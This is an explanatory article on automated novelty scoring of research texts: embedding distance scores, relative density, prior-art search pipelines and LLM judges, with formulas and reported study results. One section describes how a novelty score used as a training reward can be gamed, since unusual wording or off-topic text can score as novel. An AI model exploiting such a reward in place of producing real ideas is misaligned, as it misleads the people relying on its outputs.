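# Automated novelty scoring by embeddings and language-model judges

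## What an automatic novelty score is and where it is used

An automatic novelty score is a number or verdict that a program assigns to a text to indicate how new its ideas are compared with earlier work. No human expert takes part in the scoring, but researchers often check the program against expert ratings. Developers have built these programs mostly for scientific papers and research proposals, and have done nearly all their testing on such texts, so any claim about how the programs would score an essay or a work of philosophy is an extrapolation.

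Research funders want automatic novelty scores because they have more papers than anyone can read. *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* (Demes, 2026) describes expert review as slow, expensive, subjective and impractical for portfolios of thousands of papers. (OpenAlex is a free catalogue of the research literature.) Builders of AI systems that propose research ideas have a similar problem. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that their bottleneck has moved from producing ideas to choosing among them before paying for experiments.

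### New compared with what, and when

A paper is novel only relative to some body of prior work, a principle that Liu and Zhai (2026) start from in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*. The text being examined is the candidate, and the earlier texts that count as prior work are its reference pool. The correct answer for the same candidate can change when the pool changes. It can also change with the date, because new publications add to the prior work. A research plan that is new in March can be old by June if another group publishes it in April.

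Zhao and Zhang (2025) point out in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* that no knowledge base covers every discipline and period, so almost every measure captures only local novelty. A high score therefore means that the program found nothing similar in the pool it searched, but someone may still have had the idea before.

Novelty is also easy to confuse with related properties, especially quality, although a careful replication can be excellent science without containing a new idea. Human raters have trouble separating the two. Liu and Zhai took papers that reviewers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had rated highest and lowest for novelty, and kept only those on which the reviewers agreed. High or low technical novelty matched acceptance or rejection for 93.5% of these papers, and high or low empirical novelty did so for 97%. On such data, a program that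 only recognized good papers would appear to be good at detecting novelty.

The difference between novelty and impact is easier to see. Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity was novel from the start but, as Zhao and Zhang recount, went unrecognized for some 34 years. Surprise also differs from novelty because it depends on the reader, so the same paper can surprise one person and bore another who already knew the result.

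In AI training, "novelty" can also mean something that has little to do with prior work. *ExTra* (2026) describes a training method that stores a language model's earlier answers to a question and gives a "novelty" bonus to a correct answer that differs from them. The bonus rewards diversity among the model's own answers, which can all differ from one another even if they all appear in textbooks.

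Novelty itself comes in several kinds. For *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*, Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,226 survey responses from scientists about their own papers. The researchers asked separately whether the work was new in what it created, discovered and explained. Most of the indicators they tested picked up some kinds of novelty, but none captured all of them well, and the researchers advise against relying on a single indicator.

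### An old idea in new words

An invented example helps to show what a score has to cope with. Suppose that a program receives this research proposal:

> *Role-blind rule selection.* Designers of a multi-agent system should fix the rules of interaction before assigning roles to agents, since some roles bring much smaller rewards than others. They should choose the rules as if they might be given any role themselves and couldn't estimate the odds. Rules chosen this way protect the role with the smallest reward.

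The proposal cites no one, but its argument is one the philosopher John Rawls made in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or aims in life. He argued that they would look after the worst-off position, since any of them might end up in it. The proposal applies the same reasoning to agents and roles instead of citizens and social positions.

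Whether its central idea counts as novel depends on the pool it is compared with. The idea is not novel against a pool that includes Rawls. A pool of engineering papers on multi-agent systems may contain nothing close to it, and a high score would then be correct for that pool even though the idea is older. The idea would probably count as new in any wording against a pool that stops in 1940, because the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi did not publish their own versions of choice without knowledge of one's place until 1945 and 1953.

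An expert might still give the proposal some credit for the new setting. Zhao and Zhang, drawing on earlier work by Shi and Evans, distinguish novelty of content from novelty of context, where old content can seem new to an audience that has not seen it before. The role-blind proposal has some novelty of context but hardly any novelty of content. An expert can explain this in a sentence, but a single score combines the two, and readers can't recover them from it.

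Liu and Zhai distinguish two ways of repeating earlier work. Surface redundancy is a copy or close paraphrase, such as a page of Rawls with synonyms swapped in. Conceptual redundancy repeats earlier ideas in a text that does not closely resemble any one source, as the role-blind proposal does. They tested ten systems and found that surface redundancy was largely solved but conceptual redundancy was not.

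### Three kinds of score

**Distance scores** measure how far the candidate is from a pool of earlier texts, with higher scores for greater distance. Most now use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or more, that a trained model assigns to a text. Training adjusts the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A single number in the list usually has no meaning that a person could name, so distance scores compare whole lists.

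The usual comparison treats each list as an arrow and looks at the angle between two arrows. For embeddings *a* and *b*,

cosine distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |*a*| is the length of the arrow. Take lists of just two numbers. If a paper on the veil of ignorance has the embedding (4, 3) and a paraphrase of it has (3, 4), the products sum to 24, each arrow has length 5, and the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If a paper on protein folding has (−3, 4), its products with the first paper sum to zero and the distance is 1. Arrows that point in exactly opposite directions would have a distance of 2. To get from such pairs to a novelty score, a designer still has to choose a rule, for example the distance to the nearest text in the pool or the average over several.

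**Prior-art checks**, which take their name from patent examination, search the literature for predecessors of the candidate and compare it with what they find. The system in *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) extracts the candidate's content, retrieves and ranks related papers, compares the candidate with them, and writes a summary that cites its evidence. Among the systems that Liu and Zhai tested, the one from *The AI Scientist*, an early automated research pipeline, returns only a yes or no after its search. Cited evidence lets a doubtful reader open the paper and check the comparison. The search is the weak point because it can miss predecessors described in different terms. For example, a query about agents and role assignment may never find a book about justice.

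**LLM judges** are the simplest to set up. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue and answer text. A developer makes one a judge by writing instructions that describe novelty, adding the candidate and requesting a verdict. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common formats. In pointwise judging, the model is given one idea and, in this paper's version, judges whether it is novel enough for a top AI conference. In pairwise judging, it is given two ideas and picks the more novel one. Some judges break the verdict into parts. The one in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) marks a research question separately for originality, filling a gap, non-obviousness and relevance.

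Unless the developer supplies related papers, an LLM judge's reference pool is whatever the model retained from its training. Nobody can list that pool, edit it or say exactly where it ends, but it is very wide. A general-purpose model's training data almost certainly covered Rawls's work on justice, which an index of engineering papers does not include. The model may still not connect a proposal to that work if the proposal doesn't mention justice.

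Real systems often mix these designs. An indicator from the Jülich research centre in Germany won the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, a recent competition to match expert ratings. It has an LLM read a paper and some of the works that paper cites. As Demes describes it, the model reconstructs the state of knowledge at the time of publication, then collects and weighs arguments for and against the paper's novelty. It produces a score from 0 to 100, an interval that expresses confidence and a written justification. The role-blind proposal would expose a gap in this design, because an author who doesn't credit Rawls wouldn't cite him either, and the model would have to recall his work from memory.

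Scoring novelty from text is fairly recent, and older indicators use citations instead. Some look for unusual combinations in a paper's references. *Bias against Novelty in Science*, for instance, measures whether a paper cites a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and adjusts for how hard the combination was to make. Another indicator, the disruption index, uses the citations that a paper later receives. In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested whether indices of this second type could find papers independently verified as highly disruptive, and whether they could do so better than plain citation counts. None of the indices met both requirements. Citation-based indicators can rarely be applied to a newly generated idea, because it has no later citations and often no reference list.

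### What people use the scores for

AI research systems use novelty scores to filter the ideas they generate, dropping those that look old before using computing time on experiments. Liu and Zhai note that some of these filters check ideas against the literature, while many more rely on the model's memory or only rank the generated ideas against one another. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), for example, one such step uses a prompt that gives an LLM a list of ideas for the same research question and tells it to analyse their novelty, so that the system can keep the best. If a filter lets an old idea through, someone may eventually recognize it, but if it drops a new one, probably no one will ever find out. Old ideas certainly do get through, since Xin and colleagues found that evaluators with access to literature search consistently mistook already published ideas for novel ones.

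Developers also use the scores to compare whole idea-generating systems. According to Sternlicht and colleagues, a paper that introduces a new system typically uses its own ad hoc LLM judge and rarely justifies how that judge works. Random errors do less harm here than when scores are used to filter individual ideas, because they tend to cancel in an average over many ideas. But if the judge consistently favors one system's style, averaging won't remove that bias, and it would look just like a real advantage.

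Funders initially want to use novelty scores to describe existing literature. Demes reports that the UK Metascience Unit, a government-backed body that studies how research works, expects interest from many of the roughly 100 research teams it funds. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot novel research* (Anajama, 2026) says that the University of Sussex group that designed the challenge plans a toolkit for funders and policymakers. Existing papers were written before the score existed, so researchers had no reason to tailor them to it. They would have a reason to do so with new papers if grants came to depend on the score, and both OpenAlex and the challenge's organizers name gaming or perverse incentives among their concerns.

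The most demanding use of a novelty score is as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) uses a novelty score this way. For each generated idea, a program searches online for related work, takes four papers, and computes the average cosine similarity between the idea and the papers. The idea earns the novelty reward only if this average is below 0.5. The only other reward is for following the required format.

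The average novelty score of the model's ideas rose from 49.36 to 62.06. The only other evidence is one before-and-after example, on predicting the three-dimensional structure of RNA. Before training, the model proposed a conventional combination of known parts; afterwards, it proposed a "dual-branch transformer" with a "differentiable physics engine". The second answer is more specific and may well be newer. But the reward could not be used to distinguish a new idea from an old one described in unusual terms. Under its formula, a completely off-topic answer would have received just as high a reward if it was far enough from the four papers.

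This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026) passes this on as a warning about measures of novelty and disruption. In ordinary papers, new ideas often need new terms, so a score that responds to unusual text tends to track new ideas reasonably well. But if a generator writes a thousand proposals and we keep the ten that score highest, some will contain new ideas and others will only have unusual wording. If odd wording is easier to produce than a new idea, the share of proposals with only unusual wording grows as the selection gets stricter, and training on the score has the same effect. This process can produce the role-blind proposal without anyone intending to deceive. A good record on published papers would not have revealed the problem, because almost nobody wrote those papers to raise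 the score.

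## Scoring novelty by distance from earlier texts

To compute a distance score, a developer chooses a pool of earlier texts, converts the candidate and the pool into embeddings, finds the pool texts closest to the candidate, and turns their distances into a number. The developer's choices at each step can change the result.

### From a text to its neighbours

Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, built an unusually large comparison pool of about 25.4 million papers from the biomedical index PubMed and 2.6 million from the preprint server arXiv. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares each article only with articles in the same field from the previous two years. With such a short window, an idea published twenty years ago and then forgotten would look new.

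Most of these systems embed only a paper's title and abstract. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding*, used word2vec, an older technique, to give each word a list of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to appear around it. They averaged the lists for all the words in the title and abstract to get one list for the paper. Newer models process a passage as a whole, so word order can affect the result. Wang and colleagues used one that produces 1,024 numbers per text.

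A search program then finds the candidate's nearest neighbours, the pool texts at the smallest distance from it. Some developers use cosine distance and others use Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the tips of the two arrows. The choice usually makes little difference. If every arrow has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both give the same neighbours. When Wang and colleagues switched from one to the other, none of their accuracy figures changed by more than 0.015.

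### From distances to a score

The simplest rule uses only the closest text. Writing *d*(*x*, *p*) for the distance between candidate *x* and pool text *p*,

minimum distance(*x*) = the smallest *d*(*x*, *p*) over all *p* in the pool

Yin and colleagues computed a series of scores by sorting the distances from a paper to all earlier papers and taking the values at different percentiles, where the 0th percentile is the minimum. They reasoned that if even the closest paper is far away, all the others must be too. The minimum catches near-copies well because a single close earlier paper lowers the score, but ten moderately similar papers lower it no more than one does.

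Averaging over several neighbours makes the score less dependent on a single text:

mean distance(*x*) = [*d*(*x*, *p*₁) + … + *d*(*x*, *p*ₖ)] / *k*

where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the *k* nearest texts. The information systems study uses *k* = 10. Su, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Many Heads Are Better Than One*, used *k* = 5 as part of a more elaborate score for a system in which several LLM agents discuss and write up research ideas. They split a database of papers at a cutoff year and calculated three quantities for each generated abstract:

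- Historical Dissimilarity (HD), the mean distance to the five nearest papers from before the cutoff;
- Contemporary Dissimilarity (CD), the mean distance to the five nearest papers from after it;
- Contemporary Impact (CI), the average citation count of those five later papers.

After dividing each quantity by its average for papers of the same year, they combined them:

Overall Novelty = HD × CI / CD

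An idea scores high if it is unlike past work but similar to well-cited later work. On 200 generated abstracts, the score had a correlation of 0.52 with human novelty ratings. Because the score requires papers published after the cutoff, it can test a generator on historical data but can't score an idea that is new today. It also counts impact as novelty. Mendel's paper on heredity would have scored low for decades, because hardly anyone was publishing or citing similar work.

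Scores with the same name can be calculated differently. *Dynamic Knowledge Exchange and Dual-diversity Review* (2025) reports Overall Novelty for another idea generator but averages squared distances. If all the historical distances are 1.5 times the contemporary ones, squaring raises that ratio to 2.25, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable.

All these scores use raw distances, which aren't comparable across fields. Papers in a crowded specialty are close together, so a distance of 0.15 may be exceptional there but ordinary elsewhere. One way to correct for this is to compare the density of papers around the candidate with the density around its neighbours.

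The local outlier factor does so with a ratio. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, introduced it in 2000 as a general method for finding unusual records in a database, with criminal activity in online commerce as one example. Let *r*(*p*) be the distance from a text *p* to its own *k*-th nearest neighbour. Then

reach(*x*, *p*) = the larger of *d*(*x*, *p*) and *r*(*p*)

density(*x*) = 1 / (average of reach(*x*, *p*) over the *k* nearest neighbours of *x*)

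LOF(*x*) = average of density(*p*) / density(*x*) over the same neighbours

The first line keeps very small distances from causing large swings in the density. A result near 1 means the candidate's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a result well above 1 means the candidate is more isolated than they are. No cutoff works for every dataset, because 1.1 can be remarkable in one and 2 unremarkable in another.

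Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the novelty of scientific publications*, applied this method to embeddings of paper titles alone. They checked it on 15,653 papers from a biomedical journal. Some of these had been recommended by experts with a novelty-related tag, and the study compared their average score with that of papers without such a tag. They concluded that the method was a useful complement to other tools.

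Relative Neighbor Density, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses a rank instead of a ratio. It starts with the mean distance from a text to its *Q* nearest papers, *D*(*x*). The paper calls this quantity "neighbor density", although a larger value means a less crowded area. The program finds the candidate's *P* nearest neighbours, calculates *D* for each of them as well, and counts how many have a value no larger than the candidate's:

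RND(*x*) = 100 × (number of the *P* neighbours with *D*(*p*) ≤ *D*(*x*)) / *P*

A score of 100 means that no neighbour is in a sparser area than the candidate. The researchers set *P* = 100 and *Q* = 50, so scoring one idea requires one search around the idea and one around each of its 100 neighbours. Accuracy was poor with *P* = 10 and improved little beyond *P* = 50.

### Two ideas in opposite order

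An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule matters. Suppose the pool contains texts on engineering and philosophy, including a summary of Rawls's argument. One candidate is the role-blind proposal, which restates the veil of ignorance in terms of agents and roles. The other is an image-recognition proposal that contains a new idea. Let *P* = 4 and *Q* = 2 to keep the arithmetic short.

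| | Role-blind proposal | Image-recognition proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to the four nearest texts | 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.38 | 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Minimum distance | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| *D* of the candidate | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| *D* of each of the four neighbours | 0.27, 0.33, 0.36, 0.40 | 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 |
| Relative Neighbor Density | 25 | 100 |

The role-blind proposal is much more novel than the image-recognition proposal by minimum distance, but less novel by Relative Neighbor Density. The role-blind proposal's neighbours are scattered across two disciplines, and only one of the four has a smaller *D* than the proposal does. The image-recognition proposal is in a crowded field but is more isolated than all its neighbours. A simplified local outlier factor, the average of the candidate's *D* divided by each neighbour's, produces the same ranking as Relative Neighbor Density,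 with scores of about 0.93 for the role-blind proposal and 1.66 for the image-recognition proposal.

The relative scores get the order right here, but only by luck. Suppose the summary of Rawls is the text at distance 0.30. The calculation is the same whether that text contains the same argument or only shares some vocabulary. If we replace the pool with tightly clustered engineering papers, so that each neighbour has a *D* of around 0.10, the role-blind proposal also gets 100.

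### Testing relative density without expert labels

To test their method, Wang and colleagues labeled papers as novel or not novel mainly by date and citations, instead of collecting expert ratings. In computer science, the novel papers were 80 oral or spotlight papers from the 2024 NeurIPS conference. The program chairs' comments on these papers also had to mention novelty, so their selection involved some expert judgment. The non-novel papers were the 99 most cited NeurIPS papers from 2015 to 2020. In biomedicine, the novel papers were 66 articles published in *Nature Medicine* between August 2024 and February 2025, and the non-novel papers were the journal's 99 most cited articles of the past 15 years.

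Accuracy was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel paper scores higher than a randomly chosen non-novel one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Score | Computer science | Biomedicine | Mixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Neighbor Density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Mean distance to five nearest papers | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Overall Novelty | 0.584 | 0.544 | 0.456 |

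The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 language model, the ten closest papers. It scored 0.813 in computer science but only 0.616 in biomedicine and 0.597 on the mixed set.

Within computer science, the plain mean distance did slightly better than Relative Neighbor Density. Relative Neighbor Density did better in biomedicine, but most of the difference came from using more neighbours, since a plain average over a larger neighbourhood reached 0.757. The comparison with neighbours helps mainly when a user has to rank ideas from different fields together, because raw distances in computer science and medicine had such different ranges that some old papers in one field outscored new papers in the other.

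The figure of 0.362 probably exaggerates the problem, though. If the two sets were simply combined and scored the same way, the AUROC would be at least 0.39 because of the pairs that plain distance ordered correctly within each field. Either the mixed set gives extra weight to comparisons between fields or something in the scoring changed. With an ordinary combination, the AUROC would stay above 0.6 even if the two fields' distances did not overlap at all.

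The labels are a bigger concern. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, counts as non-novel in this test. Wang and colleagues defend that choice by defining novelty as how little others have studied similar ideas, and thousands of papers have now built on that one. But this definition is close to what the score measures, because follow-up work on a highly cited paper adds similar papers to the pool and raises the paper's density. The test therefore shows that embeddings can detect a crowded topic, but not whether they can pick out the original paper among several published on the same topic in the same month.

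A program that looked only at publication year would also get a perfect AUROC of 1 on this test, because all the novel papers are from 2024 or 2025 and all the non-novel ones are older. Changes in vocabulary over the years could similarly help an embedding score separate the two groups. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their non-novel papers may be too easy to tell apart from the novel ones, but point out that no method came close to a perfect score.

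Results were much worse when the papers came from the same period. Liu and Zhai used Relative Neighbor Density to separate ICLR papers from 2022 and 2023 that reviewers had rated high or low for technical novelty, and got an AUROC of 0.42. This test is inconclusive because the ratings largely followed overall quality and the typical pool held only about 320 papers, but it is a reason not to expect 0.820 on a batch of new submissions.

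### What the embedding and the pool leave out

A distance score can only be as good as its embeddings. Yin and colleagues checked theirs by comparing the embedding distance between pairs of papers with a distance based on how many references the papers shared. The correlation was 0.22 overall, and ranged from 0.08 in biology to 0.23 in physics. They had expected only a modest correlation, because shared references are also an imperfect measure of similarity. Training a separate model for each field raised the correlation in every field except medicine, but did not improve the novelty scores.

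Embedding models are likely to be least reliable on the newest vocabulary, which matters most for scoring novelty. Before training, Yin and colleagues removed every word that appeared fewer than five times in their 23 million records, which left about a quarter of the database's keywords without an embedding. A term coined in the candidate would usually be missing too, and so would contribute nothing to the score. When Yin and colleagues trained a model only on papers up to 2010, its distances became less accurate for more recent papers, probably because more of the words were outside its vocabulary.

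The minimum distance also depends on the size of the pool. Adding a text can lower it but never raise it, so nearest-neighbour distances tend to shrink as the literature grows, even if researchers are as inventive as ever. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* deals with this by standardizing scores within each publication year. Its scores can therefore show whether one group of papers became more novel relative to another, but not whether the field as a whole became more or less novel.

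Coverage is a harder problem outside the sciences. Yin and colleagues left the social sciences and humanities out of their training text, and the pool that Wang and colleagues built from PubMed and arXiv contains little philosophy. An essay on justice could get a high score against that pool because there is nothing relevant to compare it with. Relative scores don't remove this problem. Liu and Zhai found that Relative Neighbor Density often reached its ceiling of 100 when the pool came from a different field, so a somewhat irrelevant pool and a completely irrelevant one could produce the same score.

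Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that their scores are comparable across all fields. Their mathematical argument assumes that a candidate's *D* comes from the same distribution as the values in the surrounding literature. If so, its percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, whatever the field. A stagnant field would then have the same share of high scores as one undergoing a revolution. A score of 90 would mean that a candidate is unusual for its field, which is useful for some purposes, but two candidates with that score wouldn't necessarily be equally novel.

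### Text that is only unusual

None of the formulas above measures whether the candidate makes sense. If a garbled or off-topic text gets an embedding far from everything in the pool, its minimum and mean distances are large and its local outlier factor is high. Its *D* will usually exceed that of its neighbours, in which case Relative Neighbor Density gives it 100. In fraud detection, someone normally investigates an outlier before acting on it, but there is no such step when a novelty score feeds straight into a filter or a training reward. Wang and colleagues propose their score as a reward for training models to generate ideas.

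Averaged word embeddings also ignore word order, so shuffling the words in an abstract does not change its embedding or its score. "Poverty causes illness" and "illness causes poverty" therefore get the same embedding and score, although one claim could be old and the other new.

Scores based on the words themselves have similar problems. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and *n*-gram novelty is the share of such runs in a text that do not appear in an earlier collection:

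*n*-gram novelty = number of *n*-grams absent from the collection / number of *n*-grams in the text

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) applied this measure to several models trained on Wikipedia articles. It found that 2% to 3% of the two-word sequences in the generated text were new, compared with 6% in comparable human text. Nearly all sequences longer than six words were new, although GPT-2, a larger model, sometimes reproduced passages of over 1,000 words from its training data. The measure is good at finding that kind of copying but much weaker at measuring the novelty of ideas. The researchers noted that random nonsense would count as highly novel, and almost every six-word sequence in the role-blind proposal would be new compared with *A Theory of Justice*.

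In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how well *n*-gram novelty matches creativity in prose. They collected 8,618 annotations from expert writers, who read human and AI-generated passages closely and judged whether expressions were original, made sense and suited their context. Expressions with higher *n*-gram novelty were more likely to be judged creative, but about 91% of those in the top quarter for *n*-gram novelty were not. In text from open-source language models, expressions with higher *n*-gram novelty also tended to fit their context less well. The experts judged wording rather than research ideas, so the results bear only indirectly on the novelty of an argument.

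Perplexity is a statistical relative of these scores that measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of *N* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | earlier words))

where *p*(*wᵢ* | earlier words) is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice, models often use fragments of words instead.) A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words. It is tempting to treat high perplexity as a sign of novelty, but McCoy and colleagues used low perplexity as a rough indicator of quality. In their experiments, every change of settings that made the generated text more novel also made it worse by this indicator. High perplexity can come from a new idea, but also from rare names, typing errors or bad writing, and a fluent restatement of Rawls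 might have quite a low value.

### New combinations of familiar parts

A contribution can also be new because it connects things that were already well known. Whole-text distance measures this kind of novelty badly. Suppose papers on one topic have the embedding (1, 0), papers on an unrelated topic have (0, 1), and the first paper to connect them has (1, 1). The cosine distance between the two topics is 1, but the new paper is only about 0.29 from each, so it could get an unremarkable novelty score. Modern embeddings don't combine topics this neatly, but averaged word embeddings come close.

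Yin and colleagues surveyed scientists about what was new in their own recent papers and received 825 responses. The papers' distance scores had a significant positive correlation with the discovery of new phenomena or substances, and a weak negative one with the creation of methods, materials or data. They mostly had no significant correlation with new explanations and theories. The researchers suggest that a discovery often comes with its own word or short phrase, while an explanation is more likely to combine existing concepts. If the same is true outside the sciences, distance scores would be poorly suited to philosophy, where most contributions are arguments and explanations.

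Other researchers measure distances between the parts of a paper instead. Shibayama, Yin and Matsumoto (2021), in *Measuring novelty in science with word embedding*, embedded the titles of the works that a paper cites and gave it a high score if those works were far apart in meaning. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, took a similar approach with MeSH terms, the standardized subject headings that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to biomedical papers. For every pair of headings on a paper, they combined three distances:

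- how rarely the headings and their close associates appear together in the literature (weight 0.750);
- how different they are in meaning, according to a language model's embeddings (0.073);
- how far apart they are in the official subject hierarchy (0.177).

A statistical procedure set the weights, giving more to distances that varied more across pairs. The researchers classed the most distant 10% of pairs as novel, and defined

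novelty = number of novel pairs on the paper / number of all pairs on the paper

A paper with three headings has three pairs, so one novel pair gives it a score of 0.33.

The researchers tested the measure on papers from the journal *PLoS ONE*. Of these, 874 had tags such as "new finding" or "interesting hypothesis" on H1 Connect, a site where experts recommend biomedical papers. The researchers matched each tagged paper with an untagged one from the same issue and discipline with the same number of authors, and repeated the matching five times. The tagged papers had a mean score of 0.138 and the untagged papers 0.135. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was tiny compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was over 0.09. The difference was larger for papers tagged for an interesting hypothesis, at 0.157 against 0.135.

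Zhao and colleagues' measure beat an older citation-based indicator, but their evidence that it aligns well with expert judgment is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The regressions count each tagged paper five times, once per matching, which can make small differences look more certain than they are. The scores also depend on later publications, because the papers appeared between 2007 and 2015 but the records of which headings occur together run to 2019. If a paper introduced a combination in 2008 that others then took up, their later work would have brought the headings closer together and lowered the original paper's score.

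Other designs replace the count of distant pairs with a property of the whole set. In *Beyond Pairwise Distance*, Xiang, Welke and colleagues (2026) measure the shortest total distance needed to link all of a paper's headings in a network. They tested the measure on 27 million biomedical publications, with expert-recommended and Nobel Prize-winning papers as benchmarks, and found it less sensitive to novelty that comes from entirely new concepts. Yin and colleagues found roughly the opposite weakness in whole-text distance, so the two approaches could complement each other.

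Neither would help much with the role-blind proposal. If an indexer gave it the headings "multi-agent systems" and "distributive justice", its combination score would probably be high because few papers have both. The pairing may well be new, but Rawls published the same argument in 1971.

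## Searching for prior work and comparing against it

Unlike a distance score, a prior-art check has a language model read the nearby texts to see whether they really contain the candidate's ideas. A complete check has six steps:

1. Extract the candidate's contributions, meaning the things it offers as new.
2. Write search queries about them.
3. Retrieve papers from an index.
4. Re-rank the papers and keep those most likely to contain the same ideas.
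5. Compare the candidate with the papers that remain.
6. Give a verdict, ideally with the evidence for it.

Some systems merge or skip steps. In all of them, a paper that drops out at one step can't affect the later ones, so even a perfect comparison won't help if the search missed the relevant paper.

### The AI Scientist's repeated search

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) presents a pipeline that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. The pipeline filters its ideas for novelty before running any experiments. The language model that proposed an idea also checks it. The model is told to be "a harsh critic for novelty" and can search Semantic Scholar, a free index of research papers.

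The check runs for up to ten rounds. In each round, the model receives the idea and the top ten results for its previous query, with their abstracts. It writes out its reasoning, then either writes another query or gives a decision. Its instructions are to call the idea not novel if it has found a paper that overlaps significantly, and novel if it has found none "after sufficient searching". They don't define "significantly" or "sufficient". They also advise that a query works best if the model can recall a paper's exact title or its authors. This makes the search good for checking whether a paper the model remembers overlaps with the idea, but less useful for finding one it doesn't remember.

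The program also needs a rule for cases where the model never decides, and an inconclusive search can count for or against an idea depending on the system. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the novelty checks in 17 research pipelines and found that the AI Scientist discards an idea if ten rounds pass without a decision. CoI-Agent, another pipeline, counts an idea as novel if its searches return no papers.

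Lu and colleagues ran their pipeline with four language models on three topics, and 515 of the 616 ideas (84%) passed the check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 146 of its 154 ideas, while Llama 3.1 405B passed 108 of 154. These figures don't measure how accurate the check is. Each model judged its own ideas, so Llama's pass rate may be lower because its ideas were less original or because it judged them more strictly.

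*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a later version of the system that can search the literature while forming an idea, not only afterwards. According to Liu and colleagues, this version puts its findings into a passage on related work instead of giving a separate verdict on novelty, and a person chooses which idea to run. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still describes a filter that discards ideas too close to existing work. The paper also lists naive or underdeveloped ideas and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

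### Re-ranking papers by facet

Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, point out two weaknesses in this kind of search. Keyword queries can miss relevant papers that use different words, and a model comparing an idea with over a hundred papers may overlook some of its instructions. They also cite an independent evaluation by Beel, Kan and Baumgart, in which the AI Scientist classed micro-batching, a well-established technique for training neural networks, as novel.

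The Idea Novelty Checker starts with a broad search. A language model writes queries based on the idea's keywords and on titles that a relevant paper might have. Another search compares the whole idea with passages of about 500 words from papers. If the user supplies some starting papers, the system also looks for similar ones. The system then uses embeddings to select the 100 papers closest to the idea, and a language model re-ranks these and keeps ten.

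The re-ranking compares papers with the idea on four facets: application domain, purpose (the problem), mechanism (the proposed solution) and evaluation (how to test the solution). Papers that match on all four rank first, followed by those that match on domain and purpose, then those that share a purpose, mechanism or evaluation, and finally those with only partial matches. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, compares the idea with the titles and abstracts of the top ten papers and gives a verdict with reasons. Its prompt includes 15 ideas labeled by experts.

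The system uses an explicit, generous definition of novelty. An idea counts as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation. It also counts as novel if it combines these facets in a unique way or applies them to a new domain.

To test the system, two of the researchers labeled ideas as novel or not novel, using only the papers supplied with each idea. Most of the ideas came from Scideator, an AI idea generator. Their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers kept 67 ideas on which they reached consensus and set aside 32 of them as a test set.

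The system agreed with the test labels with a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the best competing prompt, which came from an idea generator by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. The paper's claim of roughly 13% higher agreement is the relative difference between these kappas. The accuracies were 81% and 78%, a difference of one idea out of 32. A simple prompt without examples was 68% accurate.

The AI Scientist's prompt did far worse, with a kappa of 0.05. However, it reached no decision on 18 of the 32 ideas, which counted as not novel. It was also at a disadvantage because it was written for repeated searching but had to work from a fixed list of ten papers. All the systems got the same ten papers for each idea, so this test compares only how well they judge overlap, not how well they search. The Idea Novelty Checker had an advantage because the same two people labeled its examples and the test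 ideas, and many of the ideas in both sets came from the same generator.

Shahid and colleagues tested the search separately on 58 ideas that were all known to be old, 45 of them from published papers on language processing. The full system correctly called 90% of the 58 ideas not novel. Replacing the facet-based re-ranking with a ranking by general relevance cut this to 14%. The rate was 10% with embeddings alone, 9% with passage search alone and 5% with keyword search alone.

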